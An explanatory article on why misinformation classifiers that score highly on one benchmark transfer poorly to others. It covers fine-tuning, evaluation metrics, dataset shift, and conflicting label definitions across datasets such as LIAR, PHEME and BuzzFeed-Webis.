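# Why misinformation classifiers trained on one benchmark often fail on another

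## Misinformation classifiers, benchmarks and scores

A misinformation classifier is a program that labels a text, such as a news article, a headline or a social media post, usually as something like "misinformation" or "reliable". Researchers build these programs by machine learning, adjusting the program until its output matches the labels on a collection of already labelled texts. A benchmark is a public dataset of labelled texts on which researchers train and compare classifiers. Scores on benchmarks tend to be high. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) reviews 248 papers on automated misinformation detection, and about 70% of those that gave performance figures reported more than 80% accuracy on at least one task.

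These scores often do not carry over to another dataset. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained three classifiers on ISOT, a collection of about 45,000 news articles. Each reached an F1 (defined below, from 0 to 1) above 0.98 on ISOT articles not used to train it. On LIAR, a benchmark of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, all three were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement "real". Given one false and one true statement from LIAR, they ranked the false one as more suspect 54 to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) found that detectors that did well on a standard benchmark about vaccines scored up to 39.8% lower on datasets that require factual knowledge.

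Below, the source dataset is the one a classifier was trained on, and the target dataset is a different one it is then applied to. In a cross-dataset test, the classifier is trained on the source and scored on the target without further training.

### How researchers train a classifier

The usual classifier has two parts. The encoder is a large neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and the classification head is a small layer on top that turns those numbers into a label. The encoder has already been trained in a stage called pretraining, which needs no human labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the encoder BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to predict the original pieces from the words on both sides. At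 the same time, they trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original document.

Later encoders mostly vary this recipe. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated the BERT work, concluded that BERT's training had stopped too early, and got better results by changing the training settings and the amount of data. *DeBERTa* (2020) uses two vectors for each word, one for its content and one for its position. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) replaces the fill-in-the-blank task with one in which a smaller network substitutes some of the words and the main network has to detect the substitutions.

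To make a classifier out of BERT, a researcher adds the head. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the encoder's final output at that marker is a vector $C$, 768 numbers long in the smaller published model, which stands for the text as a whole. The head holds one row of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$ and computes

$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot C}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot C}}$$

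where $x$ is the text and $y$ its label. With two labels the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, against about 110 million parameters in the encoder.

Suppose that for some article $w_k \cdot C$ is 2.0 for "misinformation" and 0.5 for "reliable". The formula gives a probability of 0.82 for misinformation. Training then applies a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.20 if the dataset labels this article misinformation and 1.70 if it labels it reliable. In this stage, called fine-tuning, an optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch of texts. Devlin and colleagues ran three passes over the training data, in batches of 32, and updated every parameter in the encoder and the head.

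During training, the penalty depends only on how well the classifier predicts the dataset's labels. If a phrase, a publisher's house style or a date predicts the label, the classifier can lower its penalty by using it, just as it can by using evidence about whether the article is true. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether a text is misinformation.

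Misinformation researchers use the same method with small differences. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, added a single layer to each of several encoders, fine-tuned everything, and repeated most runs five times to see how much the score varied by chance. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, froze nearly all of a DeBERTaV3 encoder and trained little more than a new head. Two of Verma's three classifiers were linear models with no encoder, which count words and word pairs and learn one weight for each. The third had an encoder and a limit on text length, so Verma cut articles off at 256 word pieces, although the average ISOT article is about 415 words long.

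Before training, researchers randomly split the benchmark, commonly into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They use the validation set to help choose settings and decide when to stop training. The score reported in the paper comes from the test set.

Two other methods produce similar-looking labels. The first is to ask a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, whether an article is reliable. This method is zero-shot if the request contains no labelled examples from the dataset. The label definition, meaning the rule that decides which texts count as misinformation, then comes from the wording of the request and the model's training, whereas a fine-tuned classifier gets its definition entirely from labelled examples. The second method, evidence-based fact-checking, searches a reference source, such as a database of facts or a set of documents, for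 material that supports or refutes a claim. Xiao and Mayer point out that such a system is limited by the coverage of its reference source, which is thin when news is breaking. A fine-tuned classifier needs no reference source, but it can use only the text itself.

### What the scores measure

Every score in this field comes from counting four kinds of outcome. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 texts, 200 of them misinformation:

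| | Classifier's label: misinformation | Classifier's label: reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset's label: misinformation** | 120 true positives (TP) | 80 false negatives (FN) |
| **Dataset's label: reliable** | 60 false positives (FP) | 740 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of correct labels, here 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of misinformation that the classifier catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which sits close to the lower of the two:

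$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

In the example, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.63. F1 ignores true negatives, so it depends on which class counts as positive. If "reliable" is the positive class, the same table gives an F1 of 0.91. Macro-F1 avoids this dependence by averaging the F1 scores of both classes with equal weight, which gives 0.77.

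That 0.77 needs a baseline. The natural one is a constant predictor, a classifier that gives every text the same label. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes the F1 of a class as twice the correct predictions for that class, divided by the number of times the classifier predicted it plus the number of times it occurs. Let $p$ be the majority class's share of the dataset, and let the classifier always predict that class. As shares of the dataset, its correct predictions are $p$, its predictions of the majority class are 1, and the occurrences are $p$. The other class has no correct predictions, so its F1 is zero. Then

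$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

The constant predictor has a macro-F1 of 33% on a balanced dataset ($p = 0.5$), 44% in the example above ($p = 0.8$), and 47% when $p = 0.9$. Opitz shows that with two classes, a chance classifier has an expected macro-F1 of at most 50%, which it reaches only by guessing each class as often as the class occurs. A classifier with no skill can therefore have a macro-F1 in the forties on an imbalanced dataset.

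Papers compute macro-F1 in two ways. Some average the per-class F1 scores, while others average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the second method can give misleadingly high scores to heavily biased classifiers and can even change which of two classifiers ranks higher, and they recommend the first. In the example both methods give 0.77. A constant predictor gets $p/(1+p)$ under both, provided the class it never predicts counts as having zero precision.

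The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the dataset's. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect classification. The example scores 0.55. For a classifier that always predicts the same class, the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, justify setting the value to 0 by replacing the empty cells with a small number and taking the limit as it approaches zero. They also give the example of a dataset with 91 positives and 9 negatives, and a classifier that gets 90 of the positives right and every negative wrong. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. Its macro-F1 of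 0.47 also reveals the failure, but only to a reader who knows that always predicting positive would score 0.48 on that dataset.

Chicco and Jurman want MCC to replace accuracy and F1 for all two-class problems. Opitz is more reserved, and is right that although MCC gives every chance classifier the same score, its value for a classifier with some skill still changes with the class proportions. Of the common measures, only per-class recall and its average are unaffected by those proportions.

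### Three ways a target dataset can differ

A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution $P(x, y)$ of texts and labels. This distribution factors as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and each standard kind of shift changes one factor while the other factor in that product stays fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the shifts this way.

Covariate shift changes $P(x)$, the distribution of texts, but not $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the text. For example, a classifier trained only on election stories might be tested on vaccine stories that the same fact-checkers labelled by the same standard.

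Label shift changes $P(y)$, the share of each class, while the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. For example, half of a training set may be misinformation when only one in twenty posts on the platform is. The classifier from the table catches 60% of misinformation and wrongly flags 7.5% of reliable texts. With the same rates on 1,000 texts, 50 of them misinformation, it catches 30 and wrongly flags about 71. Precision falls from 0.67 to 0.30, macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.67, and MCC from 0.55 to 0.38, although the classifier separates the classes as well as before.

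Label shift also alters the probabilities the head should output. By Bayes' rule, lowering the share of misinformation from 50% to 10% divides every text's odds of being misinformation by nine, so a correct probability of 0.80 becomes 0.31, which is below a 0.5 cutoff. This change in $P(y \mid x)$ follows from the class shares alone, and someone who knows the new shares can correct for it without relabelling anything.

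Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the rule that relates texts to labels, so the same text can get a different label. For example, a satirical article may be labelled misinformation in one dataset and harmless in another. In the extreme case, every label is reversed in the target dataset, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets everything wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats concept shift as the hardest kind of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the rule, and concludes that a model needs some later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

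Real pairs of datasets usually mix covariate shift, concept shift and label shift. Going from ISOT to LIAR replaces whole articles with single statements, which is covariate shift. The labels also change, from ones that depend on who published the article to ratings of the statement itself, which is concept shift. The share of fake items only falls from 46% to 44%, so label shift can explain very little of a classifier's failure to transfer between them.

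A random train/test split does not test for any of this. Both parts come from one pool, so $P(x)$, $P(y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ agree up to sampling noise, and many researchers also force the class shares to match exactly. The test score estimates how well the classifier would do on more texts from the same pool. Verma formalizes the consequence for shortcuts by splitting each article into two components, the content that bears on its truth and the signature of its publisher. If the publishers of real and fake articles do not overlap, a rule based on the signature and a rule based on the content can score equally well on the training, validation and test sets. The researcher then cannot tell the two rules apart with the benchmark, however carefully they use the validation data.

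Researchers can build harder splits by holding out a whole group of texts instead of random ones. Verhoeven and colleagues divide one large news collection by time, event, topic, publisher, political leaning and type of misinformation, then train on some groups and test on the others. These splits test covariate shift, but they cannot test concept shift because every label in the collection comes from the same rating site under the same rule. Testing concept shift requires a target dataset with its own label definition.

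When the target dataset defines misinformation differently, the remedy is to train the classifier on some of the target's labels. In few-shot transfer, the researcher adapts a trained model to a new dataset using a handful of labelled examples, here 10 to 50, and updates either the whole network or only the head. Either way, there are far fewer examples than weights. A head with 768 inputs can fit almost any labelling of ten texts perfectly, even a random one, so a perfect fit on those ten is not evidence that the classifier will label other texts correctly. Its performance on the rest of the target depends on what the encoder learned in earlier training and on which ten texts the researcher picked.

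## Reading what each benchmark's labels mean

No method handles arbitrary concept shift, but researchers can look for it before training a classifier by reading how each dataset's makers decided on its labels. The word "misinformation" doesn't reliably show what a dataset labels. In *On Unifying Misinformation Detection*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2021) trained one model on four datasets, adapted it to several more, and described all the tasks as misinformation detection. A "positive" text in these datasets may be a false rumour, an article with errors, a teasing headline, a slanted sentence, a fragment of propaganda or a tweet with a checkable claim, and many of these texts are true.

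### Labels about truth

LIAR comes closest to a plain scale of truth. PolitiFact's journalists rate each politician's statement as pants-fire, false, barely true, half-true, mostly true or true. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators wrote the 185,445 claims in FEVER by altering sentences from Wikipedia and then judged them against Wikipedia. FEVER's labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. The last label means only that Wikipedia does not settle the claim, which may well be true.

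The BuzzFeed-Webis corpus contains 1,627 articles that nine political publishers put out over seven weekdays in September 2016. Five BuzzFeed journalists rated 1,264 of them "mostly true", 212 "mixture of true and false", 87 "mostly false" and 64 "no factual content" (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017, *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*). The mixture rating covers largely accurate stories with false headlines and stories based on unconfirmed information. "No factual content" covers opinion, comics and satire. Potthast and colleagues leave out the 64 articles without factual content and call the 299 rated "mostly false" or "mixture" fake, so about 70% of the "fake" articles are mixtures.

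PHEME consists of Twitter conversations about nine news events. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, define a rumour as a claim that is unverified when someone posts it. A rumour is therefore not necessarily false, as Zubiaga et al. (2017) point out in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*. Journalists labelled 1,067 of PHEME's 2,402 rumours true, 638 false and 697 unverified. The other 4,023 conversations are non-rumours. "Positive" can mean "rumour" in one study of PHEME and "false rumour" in another. If it means "rumour", 44% of the positives are labelled true.

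CovidTwitter is a set of 504 tweets about COVID-19, each labeled on several questions. Lee and colleagues use two of these questions, whether the tweet contains a verifiable factual claim (check-worthiness) and whether it contains false information (falsehood). A tweet that correctly reports the day's case count is positive for check-worthiness and negative for falsehood.

### Labels about wording and selection

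Annotators for three other datasets did not have to judge whether the text was true. One of them contains 38,517 tweets from 27 publishers, including the BBC, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) defines clickbait as messages designed mainly to make readers click a link, at the expense of informativeness and objectivity. Five crowd workers rated each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. One example tweet names the second most powerful brand in the world and makes the reader click to learn which is first. This tweet can be accurate and still count as clickbait.

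BASIL, the dataset from *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019), labels bias inside news articles. It covers 100 events, with one article on each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators marked passages that tend to change a reader's feelings towards the main people involved. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 1,249 (72%) contain informational bias, Fan and colleagues' term for factual content that is tangential, speculative or background and that sways the reader. When annotators disagreed about whether a detail was bias or relevant background, they checked whether the other two outlets had included it. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time doesn't have those other articles, so it lacks information the annotators used to settle these labels.

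Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues built PropagandaTC (*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, 2019) by having professional annotators mark the fragments of 451 articles that use any of eighteen propaganda techniques, such as loaded language, name calling and whataboutism. They deliberately kept only techniques that a reader can judge from the text alone, so the labels don't depend on outside facts. They dropped card stacking, for example, because spotting it requires a comparison with outside sources.

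Annotators also disagree when they follow the same rule. On the four-step clickbait scale, Potthast and Hagen measured an agreement of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Da San Martino and colleagues used a different agreement measure and got 0.30 and 0.34 for their two pairs of annotators, mostly because one person missed a fragment that the other had marked. Each pair then settled the final labels in discussion with a third person. For PHEME, a member of Kochkina's team reviewed the rumour stories from the five largest events as a non-expert and agreed with the journalists on 60 to 65% of them.

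### Turning scales into two classes

Most classifiers have two output labels, so researchers have to reduce these scales to two, which changes the task. On PHEME, Lee and colleagues followed earlier studies in dropping the unverified rumours, which are 29% of all the rumours. The loss is much larger for some events. For the unrest in Ferguson, 266 of 284 rumours are unverified, so only 18 remain. Dropping them also hides a problem with deployment, because a true/false classifier will pick a label for an unresolved claim even though neither label is correct. *ISBC* (2026), which introduces a way of coding text embeddings, instead keeps non-rumours and true, false and unverified rumours as four separate categories.

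The counts that Lee and colleagues give for their positive classes do not all match the dataset papers:

- For PHEME they list 1,067 "fake" tweets, but 1,067 is the number of *true* rumours in Kochkina and colleagues' count. Either the class names or the counts are swapped. This does not affect accuracy or macro-F1, but anyone who wants to read the model's output as a probability of falsehood has to find out which it is.
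- For BuzzFeed-Webis they list 363 fake articles, 64 more than Potthast and colleagues. That is exactly the number without factual content, so it looks as though opinion pieces and satire went into the fake class, where they make up 18%.
- For BASIL they list 1,727 biased sentences, but 1,727 is the number of marked passages, and a sentence can contain more than one. *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) gives 1,623 biased sentences out of 7,977.

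None of these differences is huge, but because of them, two studies that report results under the same dataset name may have trained on different labels.

The same ratings can give a tweet different clickbait labels, depending on how they are combined. Potthast and Hagen assign a tweet to the class that most of its raters chose, and count "considerably" and "heavily" as clickbait. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017) instead averages the raters' scores, from 0 for "not" to 1 for "heavily", and counts a tweet as clickbait if the average is at least 0.5. If three raters choose "slightly" (about 0.3) and two choose "heavily", the average is about 0.6, so the tweet is clickbait under the averaging rule but not under the majority rule.

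Thibault and colleagues faced the same problem at a much larger scale. They collected 75 datasets and mapped the labels of 36 claim datasets and 9 paragraph datasets onto one scheme. Mostly true content becomes *true*, mostly false content becomes *false*, partly true content becomes *mixed*, and anything unproven, unrelated or without information about its truth becomes *unknown*. This makes it possible to run the same quality checks on all of the datasets, which was their aim. It also merges things that have little to do with each other, especially under *unknown*:

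- In FEVER, 34% of the claims are *unknown* because Wikipedia does not settle them.
- In DeFaktS, a collection of German posts, 81% are *unknown*. Annotators had labelled only 20,008 of its 105,855 posts, and the unlabelled remainder is also 81%, so here the code seems to mean that nobody looked.
- One dataset of COVID-19 tweets is 100% *unknown*, although its annotators answered detailed questions about each tweet.

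The placement of a single rating can change many of LIAR's labels. In the harmonised collection, 52% of LIAR's statements are *true*, 20% *mixed* and 28% *false*, but Thibault and colleagues do not state which label "barely true" statements receive. In Verma's two-class version of LIAR, from the previous section, 44% of statements are fake. If that fake class is the three lowest ratings, "barely true" accounts for the 16 points between 28% and 44%. If *mixed* is "half-true", the top two ratings add up to only 36%, so the collection reaches 52% *true* only by including "barely true". This reconstruction uses rounded percentages, and the two versions may not cover exactly the same statements. If it is right, about one LIAR statement in six is fake in one version and true in the other.

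Harmonised labels use the word *false* in both datasets of a cross-dataset test, so a researcher may conclude that its definition is the same in both. Going back to the original labels is much safer.

### What experts count as misinformation

Experts disagree about how to define misinformation, so their definitions can't settle which datasets to discard. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academics to choose a definition. The most popular, chosen by 43%, was "false and misleading information". Another 30% chose the same words with "spread unintentionally" added. Across all the options, 40% chose a definition that required the spread to be unintentional, including 57% of researchers who use qualitative methods and 30% of those who use quantitative methods. By contrast, most of the dataset definitions that Verhoeven and colleagues surveyed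 require an author who *intends* to deceive, though they add that the intent is unclear or absent in several datasets, including PHEME.

Experts do agree on some kinds of content. Of those surveyed, 85% counted pseudoscience as misinformation and 79% conspiracy theories, while 77% rejected the idea that satire is misinformation. Propaganda, partisan headlines and clickbait divided them by discipline:

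| Counts as misinformation | Psychologists | Social scientists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72% | 51% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 64% | 49% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines | 54% | 57% | 22% |

Among computational scientists, whose field produces most of these classifiers, 65% counted clickbait.

*Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence* (2024) provides some evidence of more agreement. Its 42 experts, about half of them academics, largely agreed on definitions of misinformation and disinformation adapted from an earlier framework. The two results are compatible because people can share a one-line definition and still disagree about whether a given partisan headline meets it. A classifier has to learn from those decisions about particular texts.

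*The limits of machine learning models of misinformation* (Yee, 2025) argues that communities judge misinformation relative to their own informational preferences, which change over time. Yee concludes that these models are at most a kind of recommender system and do not literally detect truth. This seems right about clickbait and partisan headlines but too strong for a benchmark like FEVER. People with quite different values can usually agree on whether Wikipedia refutes a sentence, although choosing Wikipedia as the reference is itself a decision about whom to trust.

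### Four texts under five rules

The table below applies five label rules to four invented texts. Under the ISOT rule, an article is fake if it comes from a website that PolitiFact identified as unreliable. The CovidTwitter column uses the question about false information without the restriction to COVID-19.

| Text | BuzzFeed-Webis | Clickbait Challenge | PropagandaTC | CovidTwitter | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
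| A humour site that PolitiFact has not listed reports that a senator wants to replace school buses with horses | left out | negative | positive (exaggeration) | positive | negative |
| A reputable newspaper promotes an accurate article with "You won't believe what this city found under its town hall" | negative | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| A reputable newspaper reports in flat prose that a council voted to close its libraries, when it voted to keep them | positive | negative | negative | positive | negative |
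| A listed website correctly reports the monthly unemployment rate | negative | negative | negative | negative | positive |

Each text is positive under at least one rule and negative under another. A few cells are debatable. An annotator for PropagandaTC might not treat comic exaggeration as a propaganda technique, and the satirical story would be positive under BuzzFeed-Webis if its 64 articles without factual content counted as fake. The columns still differ under any reading of the rules. The Clickbait Challenge and CovidTwitter rules give different labels to three of the four texts, so a classifier that follows one rule perfectly gets those three wrong under the other.

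### A limit on any single classifier

This holds in general. Take a collection of texts and two label rules, $r_1$ and $r_2$, that disagree on a share $d$ of them. Let $h$ be any classifier, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be its error rates when each rule in turn supplies the correct labels. On a text where the rules disagree, $h$ gives one label, which cannot match both, so it makes at least one error. On a text where they agree, it makes either no errors or two. For every text $x$, then,

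$$\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq r_1(x)] + \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq r_2(x)] \;\geq\; \mathbf{1}[r_1(x) \neq r_2(x)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all the texts gives

$$e_1 + e_2 \geq d$$

Let $d = 0.3$, so the rules disagree on 300 texts out of 1,000. A classifier with 100% accuracy under the source rule then has at most 70% under the target rule, and one with a 2% error rate under the source rule has at least a 28% error rate under the target rule. A classifier that follows each rule on half of the disputed texts can reach 85% accuracy under both, and no classifier can have a higher average across the two rules. These limits apply to any architecture, so a larger encoder or more source data cannot raise them.

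The bound assumes that both rules apply to the same texts. Real benchmarks contain different texts, so a classifier could in principle follow one rule on tweets and the other on long articles without making any errors. However, a classifier trained only on source labels cannot learn to do this. The bound still applies to the target texts, because each has a label under the source rule even if nobody has written it down.

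Researchers can estimate $d$ by labelling 100 random target texts under the source dataset's instructions and counting how many of the new labels differ from the target's own. If 30 differ, $d$ is probably between about 0.2 and 0.4. Some of that will be ordinary disagreement between annotators, to which the same inequality applies. The PHEME non-expert differed from the journalists on 35 to 40% of rumour stories though both used the same rule, so on those stories any classifier's error rates against the two sets of labels must add up to at least 0.35. It makes sense to have a second person relabel the same texts under the source rule, and to attribute to the definitions only the disagreement that exceeds the disagreement between those two people.

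### The case for one underlying task

Lee and colleagues accept that their datasets differ in format and in the exact question, but argue that the texts share an "ultimate goal of deceiving their readers" and therefore often share features of language, such as a sensational style that provokes curiosity or strong emotion. If they are right, a classifier that has learned to spot clickbait has already learned some of what it needs to spot fake news.

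The premise about deception fits the datasets badly. Of the PHEME rumours that journalists could resolve, 63% were true, and someone who passes on a rumour during a hostage crisis may believe it. Most of the marked passages in BASIL are factual content from established outlets, which may want to persuade readers without deceiving them. FEVER's annotators wrote false claims because the task required it. Clickbait fits better because its writers manipulate readers, but they do it to get clicks, and the linked article may be accurate.

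The premise about style holds up better, but only for some labels. Clickbait is sensational more or less by definition. In PropagandaTC, loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 7,485 marked fragments. Potthast and colleagues trained classifiers on style features such as short character sequences, function words and readability scores. These separated hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, on publishers that were not in the training data, and satire from real news with an F1 of 0.81. They did much worse at separating fake from real articles within the hyperpartisan publishers, where the best F1 for the fake class was 0.46, below the 0.56 from labelling every article fake. In BASIL, only 28% of the marked passages are biased in their wording.

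Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa model reaches 84% accuracy on BuzzFeed-Webis, but this is weak evidence that a modern encoder picks up more than the simple classifiers from 2017. Because 78% of the articles are "mostly true", a classifier that always predicts that label is already 78% accurate. Lee and colleagues' version also appears to include the mainstream articles, which Potthast and colleagues deliberately left out of their test. Of these, 806 of 826 are "mostly true", so a classifier can gain a lot of accuracy by recognising mainstream prose. Xiao and Mayer report that some researchers believe misinformation has "fingerprints" in its language, such as emotional wording and a less varied vocabulary, but Xiao and Mayer know of no robust marker in a statement's meaning alone. A neutrally worded falsehood, like the one about the libraries, has none of these fingerprints.

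Clickbait, hyperpartisan news and much propaganda have similar wording, so an encoder trained on one of them may produce features that help with the others. The bound does not count against this, because it limits the labels of a single classifier. In multi-task training, which Lee and colleagues used, one shared encoder feeds a separate head for each label rule.

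## Comparing the texts and the sources of the labels

Two datasets can follow the same label rule and still be a poor match. One may contain tweets and the other 800-word articles. Fact-checkers may have picked the texts in one, while a web scraper collected those in the other. A researcher can find most of these differences by reading the dataset papers and doing a few counts, without training a classifier.

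### What gets one label

A dataset's unit is the size of text that gets one label. Each unit gives the classifier a different kind of text and leaves something else out:

| Unit | Example | What the classifier reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | LIAR, FEVER | one or two sentences | who spoke, when and where |
| Headline | Clickbait Challenge (teaser tweets) | a line written to attract readers | the article behind it |
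| Post | PHEME, CovidTwitter | short informal text, often with hashtags | the thread, pictures and linked pages |
| Sentence | BASIL | one sentence of news prose | the surrounding paragraphs |
| Article | BuzzFeed-Webis | several hundred words | whatever lies beyond the length limit |
| Publisher | ISOT | one article from that publisher | the publisher's record |

Papers do not always report the unit of text correctly. *Capturing Pertinent Symbolic Features for Enhanced Content-Based Misinformation Detection* (Merenda and Gómez Pérez, 2023) lists PropagandaTC as 1,594 articles, but the whole corpus has only 451, so the items must be shorter pieces of those articles.

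The share of texts that count as misinformation also depends on whether a benchmark labels claims or whole articles, and on how many false claims make an article misinformation. Suppose 5% of claims are false, independently of each other, and each article makes 20 claims. If one false claim is enough, 64% of articles (1 − 0.95²⁰) are misinformation. If most of the claims have to be false, almost none are.

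Copying an article's label to its sentences fails for a similar reason. In *MisSpans*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) split 280 fake news stories into 1,749 sentences and asked two annotators to mark the words that conflicted with the real story paired with each fake. Sentences with no conflict were labelled "true", although they came from fake stories. None of the 15 language models they tested reached an F1 of 0.5 at locating the false parts, even with the real story to compare against.

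### What a length limit removes

Encoders read a limited number of word pieces, commonly 128, 256 or 512, and researchers usually discard the rest of the text. This hardly matters for tweets, but news articles are long. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, measured ISOT and WELFake, a collection of about 72,000 English articles from four sources. The average article has 558 word pieces in ISOT and 1,127 in WELFake. For an article of that length, the limits keep:

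| Limit | ISOT | WELFake |
|---|---|---|
| 128 word pieces | 23% | 11% |
| 256 word pieces | 46% | 23% |
| 512 word pieces | 92% | 45% |

Cutting an article to 128 word pieces leaves about 90 words, roughly the headline and the first few sentences. That is enough to identify the topic and the outlet's writing style, but it omits most of the quotations and sources, and any false claim further down. Merenda and Gómez Pérez used this limit for all nine of their tasks, from tweets to full articles. Verhoeven and colleagues allowed 512 word pieces, but the median article still reached that limit in four of their six years of data.

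There is little direct evidence on how much truncating articles lowers accuracy. *Taking a Stance on Fake News* (2019) compared limits on a related task, deciding how an article relates to a claim, and reported 93.5% accuracy with 128 word pieces and 93.7% with 512. *FakeFlow* (2021) conjectures that the 512 limit explains BERT's weaker results on a dataset of long articles. Hartl and Kruschwitz (2022), in *Applying Automatic Text Summarization for Fake News Detection*, avoid the problem by splitting articles into overlapping parts of 500 word pieces and adding automatic summaries.

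How much truncation hurts a classifier probably depends on where the label comes from. A publisher's label applies equally to every paragraph, so the opening represents the article as well as any other part. If an article is labeled fake because of one claim in its ninth paragraph, cutting it to its first 128 word pieces removes the reason for the label.

Article length can also reveal the label. In Ax-to-Grind, an Urdu news dataset, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon trained a classifier on Ax-to-Grind and tested it on a second Urdu dataset, whose fake and real articles are about equally long. The classifier labelled 99.7% of those articles fake, although half were real. Haroon gives the macro-F1 as 0.005, but a near-constant predictor on balanced data has a macro-F1 of about 0.33, so 0.005 is presumably the F1 of the real class alone. The gaps are smaller in the English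 datasets, at 893 words against 679 in WELFake and 429 against 395 in ISOT. A short input limit also hides much of the gap in these datasets, because most articles in both classes reach the limit.

### Three levels of labelling

Verhoeven and colleagues sort misinformation datasets by the level at which somebody made the judgement:

| Level | What the labeller judges | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | one statement in isolation | expensive; drops the original context and usually leaves out opinions and anything unverifiable |
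| Article | the overall truth of a document | expensive, so datasets are small; one label covers claims that may disagree |
| Publisher | the publisher's record and intentions | cheap and large; individual articles may not deserve the label |

BuzzFeed-Webis has about 1,600 articles, which journalists labeled individually, while Verhoeven and colleagues' misinfo-general has 4.2 million articles with publisher-level labels. Some datasets mix levels of labeling. In the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet, a fact-checker judged one claim, and the dataset's makers gave that label to the whole article containing it. In other datasets, one class has article-level labels and the other has publisher-level labels.

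Verhoeven and colleagues checked by hand how well publisher labels fit individual articles. The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that rates news publishers. They sampled 157 articles across the publisher classes and political leanings, and judged whether each one, read in isolation, violated common journalistic norms. They judged 30 articles (19%) likely or almost certainly non-credible. Of these, 26 came from publishers that the website classes as "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience".

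So an article that looks non-credible usually comes from a badly rated publisher, but it is much less clear whether most articles from badly rated publishers look non-credible, because Verhoeven and colleagues do not say how many of the 157 came from those two classes. If more than 52 did, a third of the sample, then most articles from badly rated publishers looked acceptable. If the sample had the same proportions as the full collection, where the two classes supply about 28% of articles, the number was about 44, and 59% of them looked non-credible. If it was half the sample, only 33% did.

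Under these two assumptions, between 41% and 67% of the articles from badly rated publishers look credible, or about 11 to 19% of the whole collection. A classifier that reproduced the publisher labels perfectly would be wrong on at least that many articles if the target dataset used this kind of article label. Someone who reads an article in isolation can miss a well-written falsehood, so the share of articles that looked non-credible, 19%, may be well below the share that contained something false.

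Verhoeven and colleagues accept this noise because they want to measure how much performance falls when publishers or topics change. For that, they need only assume that a shift that lowers a classifier's score on publisher labels would also lower its score on article labels. This assumption is reasonable, but an absolute score on publisher labels still does not estimate how well a classifier finds false articles.

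### How texts get into a dataset

Fact-checkers cannot check everything, so a dataset built from their work reflects which claims they chose. PolitiFact's archive has more than 25,000 fact-checks of claims by US politicians, political organisations, public figures and social media users, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that they can verify and that have already spread, so the datasets are often heavily skewed towards false claims. In Thibault and colleagues' collection, 94% of the claims in FakeCovid are false and fewer than 1% are true, while LIAR-New is 73% false and 20% true.

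The same process removes opinion and speculation, which make up a large part of ordinary news. Verhoeven and colleagues had a language model rate how subjective the articles in misinfo-general were, and it rated about 73% as at least a mixture of fact and opinion. A classifier trained only on checkable claims gets little training on such texts.

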